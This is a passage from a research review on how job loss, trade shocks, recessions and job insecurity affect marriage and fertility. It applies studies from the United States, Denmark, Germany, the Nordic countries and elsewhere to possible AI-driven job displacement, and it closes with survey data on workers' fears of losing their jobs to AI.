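These results may not fully apply to AI-driven job loss, mainly because the workers in these studies could look for similar jobs elsewhere. Most found work quickly. Even during Finland's slump, 66% of displaced women were employed by the following year. In western Germany, job loss lowered women's employment by about 25 percentage points at first, but by only three points after five years.

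The career explanation assumes that a woman has a career to resume. A woman whose occupation AI had eliminated might have a child sooner, or react as little as the blue-collar women in Austria did. If she retrained and had to start at the bottom of another occupation, she could wait much longer and run a greater risk of infertility. Her income might also never recover, and the closure studies provide little evidence about large, permanent losses of income.

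Of these cases, the German downturns most resemble an economy where AI has made jobs scarce. They suggest that births fall further, and stay lower for longer, when displaced women have trouble finding comparable work. But the old occupations still existed, and hiring picked up when the economy recovered.

AI could also displace both partners at once, particularly if they work in the same field. Tyagi and colleagues found only 1,369 Norwegian couples in which both partners had gone through a closure, and excluded them because the estimates were too imprecise. People who never find a first job are missing from all these studies, since they have no workplace that could close. If AI mainly reduced the hiring of young people, its effect on births could be quite different from a plant closure's.

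## Men's earnings, marriage and births when local industry shrinks or booms

Studies that count births across a whole region include the effect of couples never forming, which plant-closure studies of existing couples leave out. Regional studies in the United States find that births fall when an area loses jobs held by men and rise somewhat when it loses jobs held by women.

### From men's pay to births

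In his 1973 theory of marriage, Becker argued that couples gain from marrying partly because each partner can specialise. Suppose a man can earn 50,000 a year and a woman 25,000. Their household earns 25,000 more if she stays home with a child than if he does. If his pay falls to 30,000, that difference shrinks to 5,000, so the couple has less to gain from marrying. A fall in her pay increases the gain.

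The sociologist William Julius Wilson put more weight on men's absolute economic position. He argued that the decline of blue-collar work left fewer men with the security that women look for in a husband. Both accounts predict fewer marriages when only men lose work. But if men's and women's pay fell equally, only Wilson's would clearly predict a decline. This difference matters because AI could displace both sexes. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2019), in *When Work Disappears*, could not separate the two accounts, because the shock they studied lowered young men's earnings both absolutely and relative to women's.

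If fewer couples marry or stay together, births within marriage fall. Some women have children without marrying, which offsets part of the decline. If motherhood declines less than marriage does, a larger share of mothers will be unmarried even though births fall overall.

### Chinese imports and American births

Autor and colleagues compared 722 local labour markets on the US mainland between 1990 and 2014. Areas whose factories competed with Chinese goods lost more jobs than areas whose factories made other things. Because American demand also affects imports, they used the growth of Chinese imports in eight other rich countries as an instrumental variable. They then divided each area's exposure between men and women according to how many of each worked in the affected industries.

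The table shows the effect of a one-percentage-point rise in import penetration, roughly the average increase per decade. The last two columns show what would happen if the whole rise fell on one sex's jobs.

| Outcome among young women | Actual mix of jobs | Men's jobs only | Women's jobs only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Births per 1,000 women | −1.5 | −4.7 | +2.0 |
| Currently married (points) | −1.0 | −3.6 | +2.0 |
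| Living with children (points) | −0.7 | −1.8 | +0.6 |
| Share of mothers who are unmarried (points) | +0.5 | +3.3 | −2.6 |

Women aged 20 to 39 had 86.9 births per 1,000 in 1990, so the three effects on births are about −1.8%, −5.4% and +2.3%. All three are statistically significant. The 0.6-point rise in the share of women living with children is not significant, and the 0.5-point rise in the unmarried share is not significant at the usual threshold.

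Men and women lost similar numbers of factory jobs, relative to their populations, but men also lost work outside manufacturing. Overall, a one-point rise in imports cut employment by about 1.5 percentage points among young men and 0.9 among young women. Men aged 18 to 25 who lost work mostly ended up neither working nor studying, while women of that age mostly went into education. Young men's share of the young adult population also fell by a quarter of a percentage point, and Autor and colleagues attribute about a seventh of that drop to deaths, including from drugs and alcohol.

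When a shock hits men's jobs, the rise in unmarried mothers offsets roughly two-fifths of the fall in married mothers. In 1990, about 40.5% of women aged 18 to 39 were married mothers and 12.8% were unmarried mothers. Applying the effects of the shock changes these shares to 37.4% and 14.0%. Some of the unmarried mothers may have had their children within a marriage that later ended, so births outside marriage probably offset less than this. The share of women living with an unmarried partner also fell slightly, so couples were not replacing marriage with cohabitation.

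The estimates imply that Chinese competition lowered the share of young women who were married by 2.4 percentage points over the whole period, out of an observed drop of 16.7. They also imply about four fewer births per 1,000 women, roughly equal to the entire observed fall. Other forces may have raised and lowered births by similar amounts, so this match does not show that imports explain the whole fall.

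Other studies of American labour demand have found similar results. Autor and colleagues report that Schaller (2016) found more births when men's job prospects improved and fewer when women's did. They also cite Ananat, Gassman-Pines and Gibson-Davis (2013), who found that community job losses in North Carolina reduced births to teenagers, partly because contraception and abortion became more common. This is evidence against Friedman's idea of motherhood as an alternative career, at least among American teenagers.

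### Danish women and a shrinking textile industry

In Denmark, births rose among some women who lost their jobs to Chinese competition. In *Globalization, Gender, and the Family*, Keller and Utar (2018) studied about 10,000 people who worked in textiles and clothing in 1999. The European Union lifted quotas on many Chinese goods after China joined the World Trade Organization in late 2001. Keller and Utar compared workers whose firms had made those goods with workers at other textile firms, following both groups until 2009.

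The shock cut what workers earned from their 1999 employer by about 15% of their previous pay, with no significant difference between men and women. Women then fell behind men in later jobs. But after counting benefits and other transfers, Keller and Utar found no long-run fall in income for either sex.

Among workers who were single and aged 18 to 39 in 1999, exposure raised the number of children women had by about 0.10 relative to men. This estimate is only borderline significant (standard error 0.059), and there was no clear difference among all workers aged 18 to 39. Exposed single women had about 0.07 more children than single women at other textile firms, averaged over 2002 to 2009. Part of the gap between women and men may come from a small fall in the number of children exposed men had.

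The marriage results depend even more on the comparison with men. Exposed single men became 5.5 percentage points less likely to marry, while exposed single women became only about 1.7 points more likely. Becker and Wilson would both expect the fall among men.

Births also rose for women relative to men in a larger sample of more than 900,000 private-sector workers across all industries. Women had about 0.06 more children over ten years when Chinese import penetration in their industry rose by ten percentage points. Men had about 0.03 fewer, but this estimate was not statistically significant.

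Keller and Utar explain the rise by the limited time women have left to conceive. A woman of 40 who has to start again in another industry may not have time to build a new career before having a baby, so she has the baby without waiting. The effect among textile workers was largest for women who were about 39 or 40 when the removal of the quotas began. In the wider sample, it was stronger for graduates, professionals, women in senior positions and machine operators, all of whom might have to put a lot of time and effort into a new job. Office clerks did not have more children, and women in service occupations had fewer.

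### German men and trade with Eastern Europe

Trade raised births among some workers in Germany and lowered them among others. Giuntella, Rotunno and Stella (2022), in *Globalization, Fertility, and Marital Behavior in a Lowest-Low Fertility Setting*, used a household survey that followed about 6,500 workers between 1991 and 2018. Imports from Eastern Europe lowered pay and employment in some industries, while exports to Eastern Europe raised them in others.

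The average growth in imports over the period lowered a worker's chance of having a child in a given year by 1.6 percentage points, compared with an average of 4.2%. Growth in exports raised it by 1.1 points, though this estimate is less certain. The fall due to imports was clearest among men and people without a degree, and it came from births within marriage. The estimates for women were smaller and too imprecise to rule out zero effect.

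However, trade had no clear effect on whether people were married. Men's losses can therefore reduce births without reducing marriage, probably because married couples with less money put off or give up having a child. When Giuntella and colleagues compared regions instead of workers' industries, the effect of imports on births doubled to 3.2 points. They suggest that job losses also harmed people who had worked in other industries.

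It is less clear whether German workers ended up with smaller families. The study estimates that imports cut completed fertility by 8% and exports raised it by 12%. Together, these effects would mean that trade increased family size overall, but the study's yearly estimates imply a small net fall in births. The people in the completed-fertility analysis had only 0.82 children on average, compared with 1.58 for German women born in 1976, so the data probably missed many children.

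### Why the signs differ

The American and Danish studies disagree much less when men and women are considered separately. Job losses among women raised births in both countries. The overall effect on American births was negative because about 60% of the rise in import exposure fell on men's jobs and births responded more strongly to men's losses. Keller and Utar mainly report how women's births changed relative to men's, rather than how a region's births changed.

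Benefits probably explain some of the rest. Danish transfers made up for lost earnings, which should have removed most of the income effect and left the substitution effect. Births also rose in the earlier worked example of the budget model when cash replaced a woman's lost pay. Giuntella and colleagues suggest that differences in parental leave, childcare subsidies and research methods could also explain why imports lowered births in Germany.

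But benefits can't be the whole explanation, because they also protected Finnish couples from most of the income loss after plant closures, and births still fell when the woman lost her job. Age may help explain the contrast with Austria, where the closure study covered women only up to 35 and so left out the group that reacted most in Denmark. It doesn't help explain the contrast with Finland, where women over 27 accounted for most of the fall in births.

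Another difference is that most women in the closure studies could look for similar jobs elsewhere, while many such jobs in the Danish textile industry were disappearing. By 2009, 44% of exposed workers were in services, compared with 31% of the others. If the need to retrain leads women near the end of their fertile years to have a child first, AI could have the same effect when it removes a whole occupation. Women in their twenties have time to retrain before having children, so they might wait instead.

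### Coal, fracking and the mechanism in reverse

If men's declining prospects reduce marriage and births, better prospects should increase both. The Appalachian coal boom of the 1970s and 1980s broadly fits this prediction. Marriage rates and births within marriage appear to have risen, while births outside marriage did not (Black et al., 2013).

The fracking boom of the 2000s raised wages and created jobs for men without a college degree in areas where companies could newly extract oil and gas. Kearney and Wilson found in *Male Earnings, Marriageable Men, and Nonmarital Fertility* (2018) that births rose both within and outside marriage, but marriage rates did not. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Would higher male earnings drive a marriage boom?* (2023), Kearney later wrote that the findings cast doubt on the idea that improving men's economic position will necessarily increase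 marriage.

The rise in births suggests an income effect that does not depend on marriage. Kearney and Wilson think changing social norms may explain the contrast with the coal boom. By the 2000s, having children without marrying was much more common, so a couple with more money could have a child and stay unmarried. But the two booms also happened in different places and attracted different workers, so changing norms are only one possible explanation.

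The fracking result also suggests that the effects of industrial decline may not be fully reversible. Autor and colleagues leave open whether better jobs for blue-collar men would reverse the decline in marriage. If AI reduced marriage among displaced men, restoring their incomes later might bring back some of the lost births but not the marriages.

### Women's pay relative to men's

Becker's theory implies that births should also fall when women's pay rises relative to men's, even if nobody loses a job. *When the Marriage Market Fails* (Shourian 2025), a draft paper written for the academic job market, tests this for American women aged 22 to 44 between 1980 and 2010. Women's actual pay depends partly on whether they have children, so the paper uses potential pay, predicted from the pre-1970 mix of industries and occupations and from later national wage growth.

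According to the paper's abstract, a ten-percentage-point rise in women's potential pay relative to men's lowers the share of women who are mothers by four points, reduces the average number of children by about 0.7 and delays first births by more than three years. The effects remain large after adjusting for the average pay of both sexes, which supports Becker's emphasis on relative pay over Wilson's emphasis on men's absolute position. Higher relative pay for women reduced births among married women but raised them among single women.

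These effects look too large. Women's actual pay rose from under 50% of men's to over 65% during the period. If potential pay rose as much, the estimate would imply about one fewer child per woman. The American TFR was fairly stable after 1980, so something else would have had to offset almost the whole effect. Shourian also cites Cai and Winters (2024), who found only a modest effect of women's income on births among college graduates. The direction of the result agrees with the American trade study, but its size is a poor basis for a forecast.

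### If most of the lost jobs belong to one sex

A rough calculation from the American trade estimates suggests that if a shock like Chinese competition fell equally on men's and women's jobs, a one-point rise in import penetration would reduce births by about 1.3 per 1,000 women, or 1.5%. The effect would reach zero if about 70% of the shock fell on women's jobs, and births would rise if the share were higher. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of women's job losses runs from 0.3 to 3.7 extra births per 1,000 women. That uncertainty alone would put the threshold anywhere between about 56% and 94%.

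Job losses mainly among men would probably lower births, as they did in the United States and Germany, and a larger share of children might grow up with unmarried mothers. The main reason for doubt is a Finnish study, which found that men's job loss had no effect on births among existing couples. The study could not show whether single men who lost their jobs became less likely to find a partner, as happened in Denmark.

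The effect on births is harder to predict if AI mainly takes women's jobs. The rise in births in the American study came from job losses in manufacturing, where many women may have had little prospect of promotion, and the estimate assumes that men's jobs were unaffected. A woman who lost an office job while her husband's job was also at risk would be in a very different position. The most relevant results for office workers are that births did not rise among Danish clerks and fell among white-collar women after Austrian plant closures. Neither result suggests that births would rise if AI displaced many women from clerical work.

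## What recessions do to births, and which births are later made up

Birth rates usually fall when unemployment rises. Many of the missing births come later, but some women who are in their early twenties during a recession never have the children they would otherwise have had.

### How births respond to a downturn

Sobotka, Skirbekk and Philipov (2011), in *Economic recession and fertility in the developed world*, reviewed decades of research and found that downturns typically lower birth rates by a few percent for a short time. Childless young adults react most, and completed fertility usually doesn't change. In 27 low-fertility countries between 1980 and 2008, they found that the total fertility rate fell after 81% of economic contractions and 65% of periods of stagnation (cited in Comolli, 2017, *The fertility response to the Great Recession*). The rate also falls in some years of growth,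 so some of the declines after contractions would have happened anyway.

Births may start to fall before a recession begins. Buckles, Hungerman and Lugauer (2018), in *Is Fertility a Leading Economic Indicator?*, estimated conception dates for 109 million American births. Growth in conceptions dropped several quarters before each of the recessions that began in 1990, 2001 and 2007. Conceptions were below the previous year's level by mid-2007, more than a year before unemployment rose sharply in the Great Recession. The version published in 2021 reports the same pattern in many European countries.

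Becker had expected couples to react little to short slumps because having a child takes so long. Buckles and colleagues conclude that couples look further ahead than he assumed. But whatever sets off a recession, such as trouble in the housing market, might also lower births directly. The drop before a recession is also a recent development. Buckles and colleagues found nothing as striking before the American recessions between 1968 and 1988.

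### American women followed to age 40

Currie and Schwandt (2015), in *Short and Long-Term Effects of Unemployment on Fertility*, examined whether couples later make up the missing births. They grouped nearly 112 million births to US-born women by the mother's own state and year of birth. Because these never change, they could follow each group as it aged, even though about a third of the mothers gave birth outside the state where they were born. They counted conceptions that led to a live birth and compared groups that had lived through higher unemployment at a given age with groups that had not.

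| Age at which unemployment was one point higher | Conceptions per 1,000 women in a single year | Conceptions per 1,000 women by age 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15–19 | −0.6 | No clear effect |
| 20–24 | −1.3 | −14.2 |
| 25–29 | −0.9 | No clear effect |
| 30–34 | −0.5 | No clear effect |
| 35–39 | −0.2 | No clear effect |

The last column shows the effect of unemployment averaging one percentage point higher over the five years. To compare the two columns for women aged 20–24, Currie and Schwandt multiplied a slightly smaller yearly estimate, 1.2, by five to get an initial loss of 6 conceptions per 1,000 women. By age 40 the loss was 14.2, more than twice as large. That is only 0.7% of these groups' average of 1,916 conceptions per 1,000 women, which may be why the loss rarely shows up in studies of national trends.

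The long-run estimate is imprecise. Its p-value of 0.022 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 26 fewer conceptions, which includes the initial loss of 6. So the women probably did not catch up completely, but it is less certain that the loss grew.

Women who faced higher unemployment as teenagers later caught up. An extra percentage point of unemployment when they were 15–19 meant 9.6 fewer conceptions per 1,000 women by age 25, but no clear loss by age 40.

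### Why a delay can become a loss

A woman who puts off her first child at 23 may also miss the second she would have had at 27. This could explain why most of the additional loss built up between the ages of 25 and 30, when many of the women no longer faced high unemployment.

For each extra percentage point of unemployment at ages 20–24, about 5 more women per 1,000 were childless at 40. Mothers in the study averaged 2.35 conceptions, so if these 5 women would otherwise have been typical mothers, their childlessness accounts for 12 of the 14 missing conceptions. That is probably an overestimate, because women who might easily have had no children anyway would tend to have small families. If each would otherwise have had one child, their childlessness accounts for only 5 of the 14.

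Some women had their first child late, so the effect on childlessness shrank from 0.68 percentage points at age 30 to 0.51 at age 40. Total conceptions recovered less, because a woman who starts late has less time for a second or third child.

Marriage may be part of the explanation. Each additional percentage point of unemployment at ages 20–24 raised the share of women who had never married by age 40 by about half a percentage point, almost the same as the rise in childlessness. This doesn't prove that the women who stayed single were the ones who stayed childless. Currie and Schwandt suggest that men who start work during a recession earn less for years and so become less attractive partners. This resembles what happened when Chinese imports reduced men's factory work. Longer education does not seem to be the reason, since unemployment had no significant effect on how much schooling the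 women got.

The size of the loss also fits an income effect. Earlier research estimated that young men lost about 1.5% of their long-run income for each percentage-point rise in unemployment, so the percentage fall in completed fertility was about half the fall in income. The ratio was the same in the Appalachian coal boom, when incomes rose by 6% and completed fertility by 3%.

Currie and Schwandt used their estimates to project that American women who were 20 to 24 when the Great Recession began would have about 427,000 fewer children, or 2.4%, and that an extra 151,000 of them would be childless at 40. Those women are now about 39 to 43, so researchers will soon be able to check the projection.

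If AI mainly reduced the hiring of people starting their careers, it would affect the age group that reacted most in this study. But Americans now have children later. Women in their early twenties had about 100 conceptions per 1,000 women a year in these data, compared with 52 births per 1,000 in 2025. So the most sensitive age may have moved into the late twenties, which would leave women less time to make up postponed births.

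### The Great Recession in Europe and the United States

Between 2008 and 2013 the TFR fell in 22 of the 32 countries that Comolli studied, rose in eight and did not change in two. It fell by 0.22 in the United States and by an average of 0.06 in the European Union. Births fell most where the downturn was worst, especially in southern Europe. *The Great Recession and Fertility in Europe* (Matysiak, Sobotka and Vignoli, 2020) counts 16 countries where the TFR dropped by at least 0.1 from its peak. It notes that the recession also put pressure on wages and often led governments to cut spending on families.

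Comolli compared each country's total fertility rate (TFR) with its unemployment rate the year before, allowing for the country's own long-term trend. Each extra percentage point of unemployment was associated with a TFR 0.011 lower, a drop of a little under 1%. Average unemployment across the 32 countries rose from 6.1% in 2007 to 10.4% in 2013, which would imply a fall in TFR of about 0.05, or 3%. These are correlations, but they match the American evidence well. Currie and Schwandt's short-run estimate of about 0.5 fewer conceptions per 1,000 women for each point of unemployment is also a drop of a little under 1%.

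Unemployment explains much less of the fall in the TFR in the United States. It rose by about five percentage points, which at Comolli's rate would lower the TFR by 0.055, a quarter of the actual fall. Americans may have reacted more strongly than Europeans, or the TFR may have been falling for other reasons as well.

The effect of unemployment on births also depended on women's education and how many children they already had. When unemployment rose, births fell most among women with a mid-level education. Births to the least educated women hardly changed, even though these women were more likely to be out of work. Women in their twenties and thirties had fewer first births. Among mothers, those in their late thirties and early forties responded at least as strongly as younger ones, and these older mothers have little time to make up a missed birth.

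### Why the pandemic was different

The American unemployment rate rose from 3.5% in February 2020 to 14.7% in April. In *The COVID-19 baby bump in the United States*, Bailey, Currie and Schwandt (2023) calculate from earlier recessions that the country should have had about 199,000 fewer births than the pre-pandemic trend implied, mostly in 2021. Births fell in 2020, but then women born in the United States had more children than expected.

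| Births compared with the earlier trend | 2020 | 2021 | Both years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mothers born in the United States | −31,000 | +71,000 | +40,000 |
| Mothers born abroad | −45,000 | −39,000 | −85,000 |
| All mothers | −76,000 | +32,000 | −45,000 |

(The rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.)

Births to foreign-born mothers began to fall in January 2020, too early for the pandemic to have affected the decision to conceive. Scientific American attributes the 2020 decline largely to border restrictions, which kept women from travelling to the United States to give birth. Counting all mothers together would therefore overstate the reaction to the recession.

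The rise among US-born mothers was strongest for first births and for women under 25. Among older women, it was largest at ages 30–34 and among college graduates. In California, the TFR of US-born women was still about 4% above trend from January 2022 to February 2023, when the data end, so the extra births were more than a few months of catching up.

Income support may have prevented a larger fall in births. Congress sent most households cheques of $1,200 and added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, which left many low-wage workers with more than they had earned before. Kearney and Levine suggest in *The US COVID-19 Baby Bust and Rebound* (2022) that this support weakened the usual link between unemployment and births. They cite a study by Dettling and Kearney in which unemployment affected births less where benefits replaced more of people's pay.

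Kearney and Levine compared states and still found that births fell more where unemployment rose more and where household spending dropped further. The association with unemployment weakened once they adjusted for spending, which suggests that part of the effect came from tighter budgets. Births then rebounded more in states where jobs and spending recovered faster.

But income support cannot easily explain why births to college graduates rose above trend, because fewer of them depended on unemployment benefits. Working from home may have made it easier for these women to have a child, according to Northwestern University's *A pandemic ‘baby bump’ is happening in the U.S., study finds* (2022). The recession was also unusually short. Unemployment had fallen to 6.9% by October 2020, and many people who lost their jobs could expect to return to them. This is the main reason the pandemic is a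 poor guide to how lasting job losses would affect births.

### Births that did not come back

After the Great Recession, births kept falling long after economies had begun to grow again. In the United States, the TFR dropped from 2.12 in 2007 to 1.73 in 2018. The decline in the Nordic countries surprised demographers more, because those countries have generous family benefits and most came through the crisis fairly well.

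*Beyond the Economic Gaze* (Comolli, Neyer and colleagues, 2020) used population registers to compare births after the early 1990s recessions with births after 2008 in the five Nordic countries. Norway had the mildest downturn of the five in 2009, when its economy shrank by 1.6%. Yet after adjusting for age, childless Norwegian women were about 35% less likely to have a first child in 2017 than in 2008, and childless Finnish women were almost 30% less likely. Second births changed much less in most of the countries.

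Finland had reacted very differently to its much deeper slump in the 1990s. The TFR hardly moved, and highly educated women became slightly more likely to have a first child. Women who lost their jobs in the plant closures of those years did have fewer children, so births among other women must have offset the loss in the national rate.

Women over 30 also behaved differently after the two recessions. Five years into the 1990s crisis, first-birth rates in this age group were 25% higher in Iceland and Denmark, and 10% higher in Norway and Finland, as women had the children they had put off in their twenties. After 2010 the usual catching up stopped, and the same rates fell in most of the countries, typically by 10–15%.

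Government policy can explain part of the contrast. At the start of its crisis, Finland raised the allowance for parents who looked after small children at home by 30% and guaranteed day-care places for children under three. Sweden cut benefits deeply, and its first-birth rates were still 40% below their 1990 level at the end of the decade. But policy does not explain the pattern after 2008, when Norway used its oil revenue to protect households, avoided welfare cuts and still had the largest fall in first births. Comolli and colleagues also note that births declined among educated women, whom benefit cuts hardly affected.

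### Rival explanations for the long decline

Perhaps the recession did lasting damage to people's finances or their confidence. The financial damage looks too small to explain the fall in births. Currie and Schwandt projected a 2.4% fall in completed fertility among the women they expected to suffer most, while the American TFR fell by 18% between 2007 and 2018. Postponement accounts for some of the drop in the TFR, but the gap between the two figures is very wide.

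Economic uncertainty could keep discouraging births even after unemployment recovers. N-IUSSP's *Fertility in the time of economic crisis*, a summary of Comolli's 2017 study, argues that this happened in countries where unemployment had returned to its earlier level. Comolli used an index of uncertainty about economic policy, based partly on newspaper coverage and disagreement among forecasters. In the eight countries with such an index, a 50-point rise was associated with a TFR about 0.03 lower, and roughly half of the association remained after she adjusted for unemployment. However, across the wider set of countries, consumer confidence no longer had a clear association with births after the same adjustment. Her data also end in 2013, before much of the decline.

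Comolli and colleagues suggest that births kept falling in the Nordic countries because people have become more worried about the world as a whole, including climate change, wars and distant economic crises, but they did not test this idea.

Kearney and Levine look beyond the economy to explain falling birth rates in high-income countries. They argue that each new generation of adults has given parenthood a lower priority, a change they call "shifting priorities", as norms about work, childrearing and leisure have changed and people have found more things to do with their time and money. Their explanation is consistent with birth rates falling in countries with very different economies and continuing to fall through good years. But priorities are hard to observe apart from the choices they are supposed to explain. If people have fewer children because housing or childcare is out of reach,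 parenthood can look like a lower priority even when they want children as much as ever.

Surveys offer a more direct test. Fernández, Berniell and Onofri (2026), in *Falling Fertility*, used two international surveys that asked about attitudes and family plans roughly ten years apart. The average ideal number of children fell from 2.42 to 2.31 between 2012 and 2022, and the share of people who intended to have a child within three years fell from 28% to 21%. Three changes in attitude stood out:

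- More people thought that children restrict their parents' freedom.
- People became more supportive of mothers of young children having jobs. This mattered most among the university-educated.
- Fewer people believed that men or women need children to lead a fulfilled life, which made the largest contribution to the fall in intentions.

These results support Kearney and Levine, but they do not show whether people's beliefs changed before their plans did. Someone who has given up on having children might come to believe that life is complete without them. The ideal number of children also fell by only about 5%, while the share who planned to have a child soon fell by a quarter. People may still want almost as many children but be waiting, or see more obstacles to having them.

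The surveys fit less well with Goldin's explanation for the earlier, longer decline. She argues that women gained education, careers and control over childbearing, while too few men could credibly promise to share the work at home. Fernández and colleagues find that changes in the division of housework contributed little to the recent fall in family plans. Both could be right, because Goldin's argument mainly concerns the decades before the Great Recession.

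Smartphones are another possible cause of falling birth rates. AFP's *Killing the mood* (2026) reported on new American studies that treat them as a key cause. Smartphones spread across rich countries in the years after 2007, regardless of local economic conditions, which fits the timing of the decline. But the Great Recession also began in 2007, so timing alone cannot separate their effects. Phones could also work through other explanations on this list, for example by showing people more alarming news or more attractive ways to spend their time.

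The evidence is strongest that people's wishes and plans for having children have changed, and weakest for any single cause of that change. A recession could have started the fall in births in many countries without being the reason it continued.

### Blaming or crediting the economy

The effect of a future shock is easy to overstate if births are already falling. The American TFR fell by an average of about 0.035 a year between 2007 and 2018. At Comolli's rate, unemployment would have to rise by about three points in a year to lower the TFR by the same amount. If AI raised unemployment by that much while the earlier decline continued at the same pace, only about half of the fall in births would be due to AI, but anyone who simply compared births before and after would attribute all of it to AI.

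AI could reduce births even while unemployment is low. Conceptions fell before jobs disappeared in the last three recessions that Buckles and colleagues studied, so people who expect AI to take their work might have fewer children while they are still employed. Job losses could also do harm even if birth rates stayed steady. Births held up in 2021 partly, it seems, because the government had replaced so much lost income.

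Researchers could get better evidence by comparing places where AI had displaced more workers with places where it had displaced fewer, much as Kearney and Levine compared states during the pandemic. But if AI caused a slump and the economy later recovered, births might stay low for reasons unrelated to AI, just as they may have stayed low after 2009 for reasons unrelated to the recession.

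## Job insecurity and the fear of losing work

People who fear losing their job may also put off having children. Much of the evidence comes from workers on temporary contracts, who know their job is due to end. They are an imperfect stand-in for people who fear losing work to AI, because they also tend to earn less than permanent staff.

### Temporary contracts in Europe

*Employment Instability and Fertility in Europe* (Alderotti, Vignoli and colleagues, 2021) pooled the results of 49 papers that together covered the early 1970s to 2015. It reports them as odds ratios. If 10% of women on permanent contracts have a child in a given year, an odds ratio of 0.86 means about 8.7% of women on temporary contracts do.

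| Odds ratio for having a child | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temporary contract, compared with permanent | 0.86 (0.82–0.89) | 0.94 (0.88–0.99) |
| Unemployed, compared with employed | 1.08 (1.03–1.14) | 0.91 (0.82–1.01) |

(The ranges have a 90% probability of containing the average effect.)

The higher odds for unemployed women seem to contradict most of the plant-closure studies, but most of the 49 papers only compared women with and without work, and plans for a baby can affect whether a woman has a job. The employed group also included women on temporary contracts, who had few children. When Alderotti and colleagues compared each group with permanent employees only, the odds ratio was 0.98 for unemployed women and 0.90 for women on temporary contracts. Among men, the unemployed had the lower ratio, at 0.87 compared with 0.93 for those on temporary contracts.

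Women with an insecure job were less likely to have a child than women with no job. Perhaps a woman on a temporary contract risks her chance of a permanent one if she takes leave, while an unemployed woman has less to lose.

The link between temporary contracts and births also varied across Europe. Among women it was strong in southern Europe (0.81), weaker in a western group that included France and the United Kingdom (0.89), and unclear in the German-speaking countries (0.96). The Nordic figure was the lowest, at 0.74, but it is based on only three estimates and has a range of 0.44 to 1.05. Alderotti and colleagues attribute the southern result to weak support for families and to labour markets in which young people can get stuck in insecure, badly paid jobs.

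Low pay may explain much of the link between temporary work and fewer births. Studies that adjusted for income found odds of a birth for temporary workers about 11% higher than studies that did not, a difference roughly as large as the average gap between temporary and permanent workers. The estimate is imprecise, ranging from about 2% to 20%. Still, a permanent employee who worries about AI has not yet lost any pay, so the figures for temporary workers probably overstate the effect of worry alone on births.

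### When a job becomes secure

If job insecurity delays births, people should be more likely to have children once they get a secure job. A study by Olga Gorodetskaya and colleagues found that both male and female academics at Italian universities generally waited for a permanent post before having a first child, according to Fondazione Bruno Kessler's *Stable employment encourages the decision to become a parent* (2026). Childless women with permanent posts were also more likely to intend to have a child soon.

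Women who got a permanent post by age 35 were significantly more likely to become mothers, but those who got one later were not. This fits the argument in *Addressing the repro-paradox* (Kocourková, 2026) that careers and housing delay parenthood while the biological limits stay the same. However, women still childless after 35 may include a larger share who never wanted children, and some academics may have sought a permanent post because they were planning a family.

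Job security made no difference to whether the Italian academics had more children after the first. Alderotti and colleagues, by contrast, found a stronger link between temporary contracts and births among people who were already parents, but they had only eight estimates for parents. Academics who had a first child before getting a permanent post may also be those least deterred by insecurity.

A steady job seems to matter for women outside universities too. Greulich and Rendall, in *Women’s stable employment and first births in Europe*, used a survey of couples in 24 countries between 2004 and 2017. Couples were most likely to have a first child if both partners had worked full-time for a full year, and least likely if neither had. At every level of education, women who had worked full-time in both of the two years before the pregnancy had the highest chance of a first birth. The study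 covered only women who had lived with a partner for some time.

### Experiments with imaginary families

People with secure jobs differ in many other ways from people without them, so some researchers run experiments that randomly assign hypothetical economic circumstances. In *Economic resources and parity among US women*, Behrman, Marshall and Percheski (2026) asked 1,794 American women aged 18 to 35 to choose between descriptions of families in which the number of children, economic resources and other features varied at random. They found no evidence that the women preferred larger families when the household was well off or smaller ones when money was short. Both preferences would be expected if women wanted more children when they could afford them.

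This counts against a simple income effect on how many children women want. It is weaker evidence about insecurity, because a woman can want two children however secure her job is, but still wait for a secure job before having the first. Consistent with this, ideals fell much less than plans in surveys by Fernández and colleagues. Attitudes may also differ between countries. Kurowska, Matysiak and colleagues found that plans for children in Poland depended on economic security and housing, though reproductive rights mattered at least as much to many women, according to Population Europe's *Beyond the usual suspects*.

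### From intentions to births

*Lives, Choices and Futures* (2026), a United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA) survey of more than 108,000 internet users aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries, found that 87% considered stable employment an important condition for becoming a parent. When an earlier UN survey asked more directly about obstacles to having the children people wanted, only 21% named job insecurity and 19% fear about the future, according to Global Issues' *Social and economic barriers, not choice, driving global fertility crisis* (2025). Many of the people who agree that a steady job is important already have one or would have a child without it.

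Stated plans also don't reliably predict births. Among childless people aged 35 to 39 in the 2026 survey, 72% of women and 79% of men still wanted to become parents, according to UNFPA's *New data show barriers to partnering and parenting* (2026). Many of those women have little time left to have children.

When fewer couples plan to have a child, births will usually fall by a smaller percentage than plans do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of every 100 couples plan to have a child within three years and half of them do, while 5 of the other 70 have one anyway. That makes 20 births. If fear about work cuts the number of couples with plans to 25, and both groups have children at the same rates as before, there will be about 18 births, a drop of about a tenth, compared with a sixth for plans.

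### Migrants in Sweden and Norway

Job insecurity discourages some groups from planning children more than others. Among people born in Sweden and Norway, those with uncertain jobs are less likely to plan children. But Mimmi Lounela of Stockholm University found much higher intentions among migrants from non-Western countries with similarly uncertain jobs, according to Population Europe's *Why job insecurity discourages parenthood for some, but not for others*. Among men without a permanent job, the share who intended to have a child was about 37 percentage points higher for these migrants than for natives, and among men who thought they were likely to lose their job, it was 28 points higher. The gaps among women were somewhat smaller.

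Many migrants come from countries where families are larger, so they might have higher fertility intentions than natives even in secure jobs. These figures therefore do not show that insecurity makes migrants want more children. Lounela's explanation is that people born in Scandinavia see a stable job as something to have before children, while many non-Western migrants do not, partly because insecure work is normal for them. She also mentions the idea that a child can provide stability, which resembles Friedman's theory of motherhood as an alternative career.

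### How much people fear AI

American workers surveyed in March 2026 put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20% on average (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026, *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*). The researchers had previously asked this question only of workers who used AI in their jobs. In a separate 2024 survey, workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason within a year at 13%, which would come to about 24% over two years. Either AI has made people much more worried about their jobs, or many of them give high numbers when a question mentions AI.

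Individual estimates varied widely around the average. Among people who did not use AI at work, 53% put the risk below 5%. Those who did use it gave higher estimates, averaging 25%, and a tenth of them thought they were more likely than not to lose their job. People who used AI for more hours a week also saw a higher risk than others in the same broad occupation.

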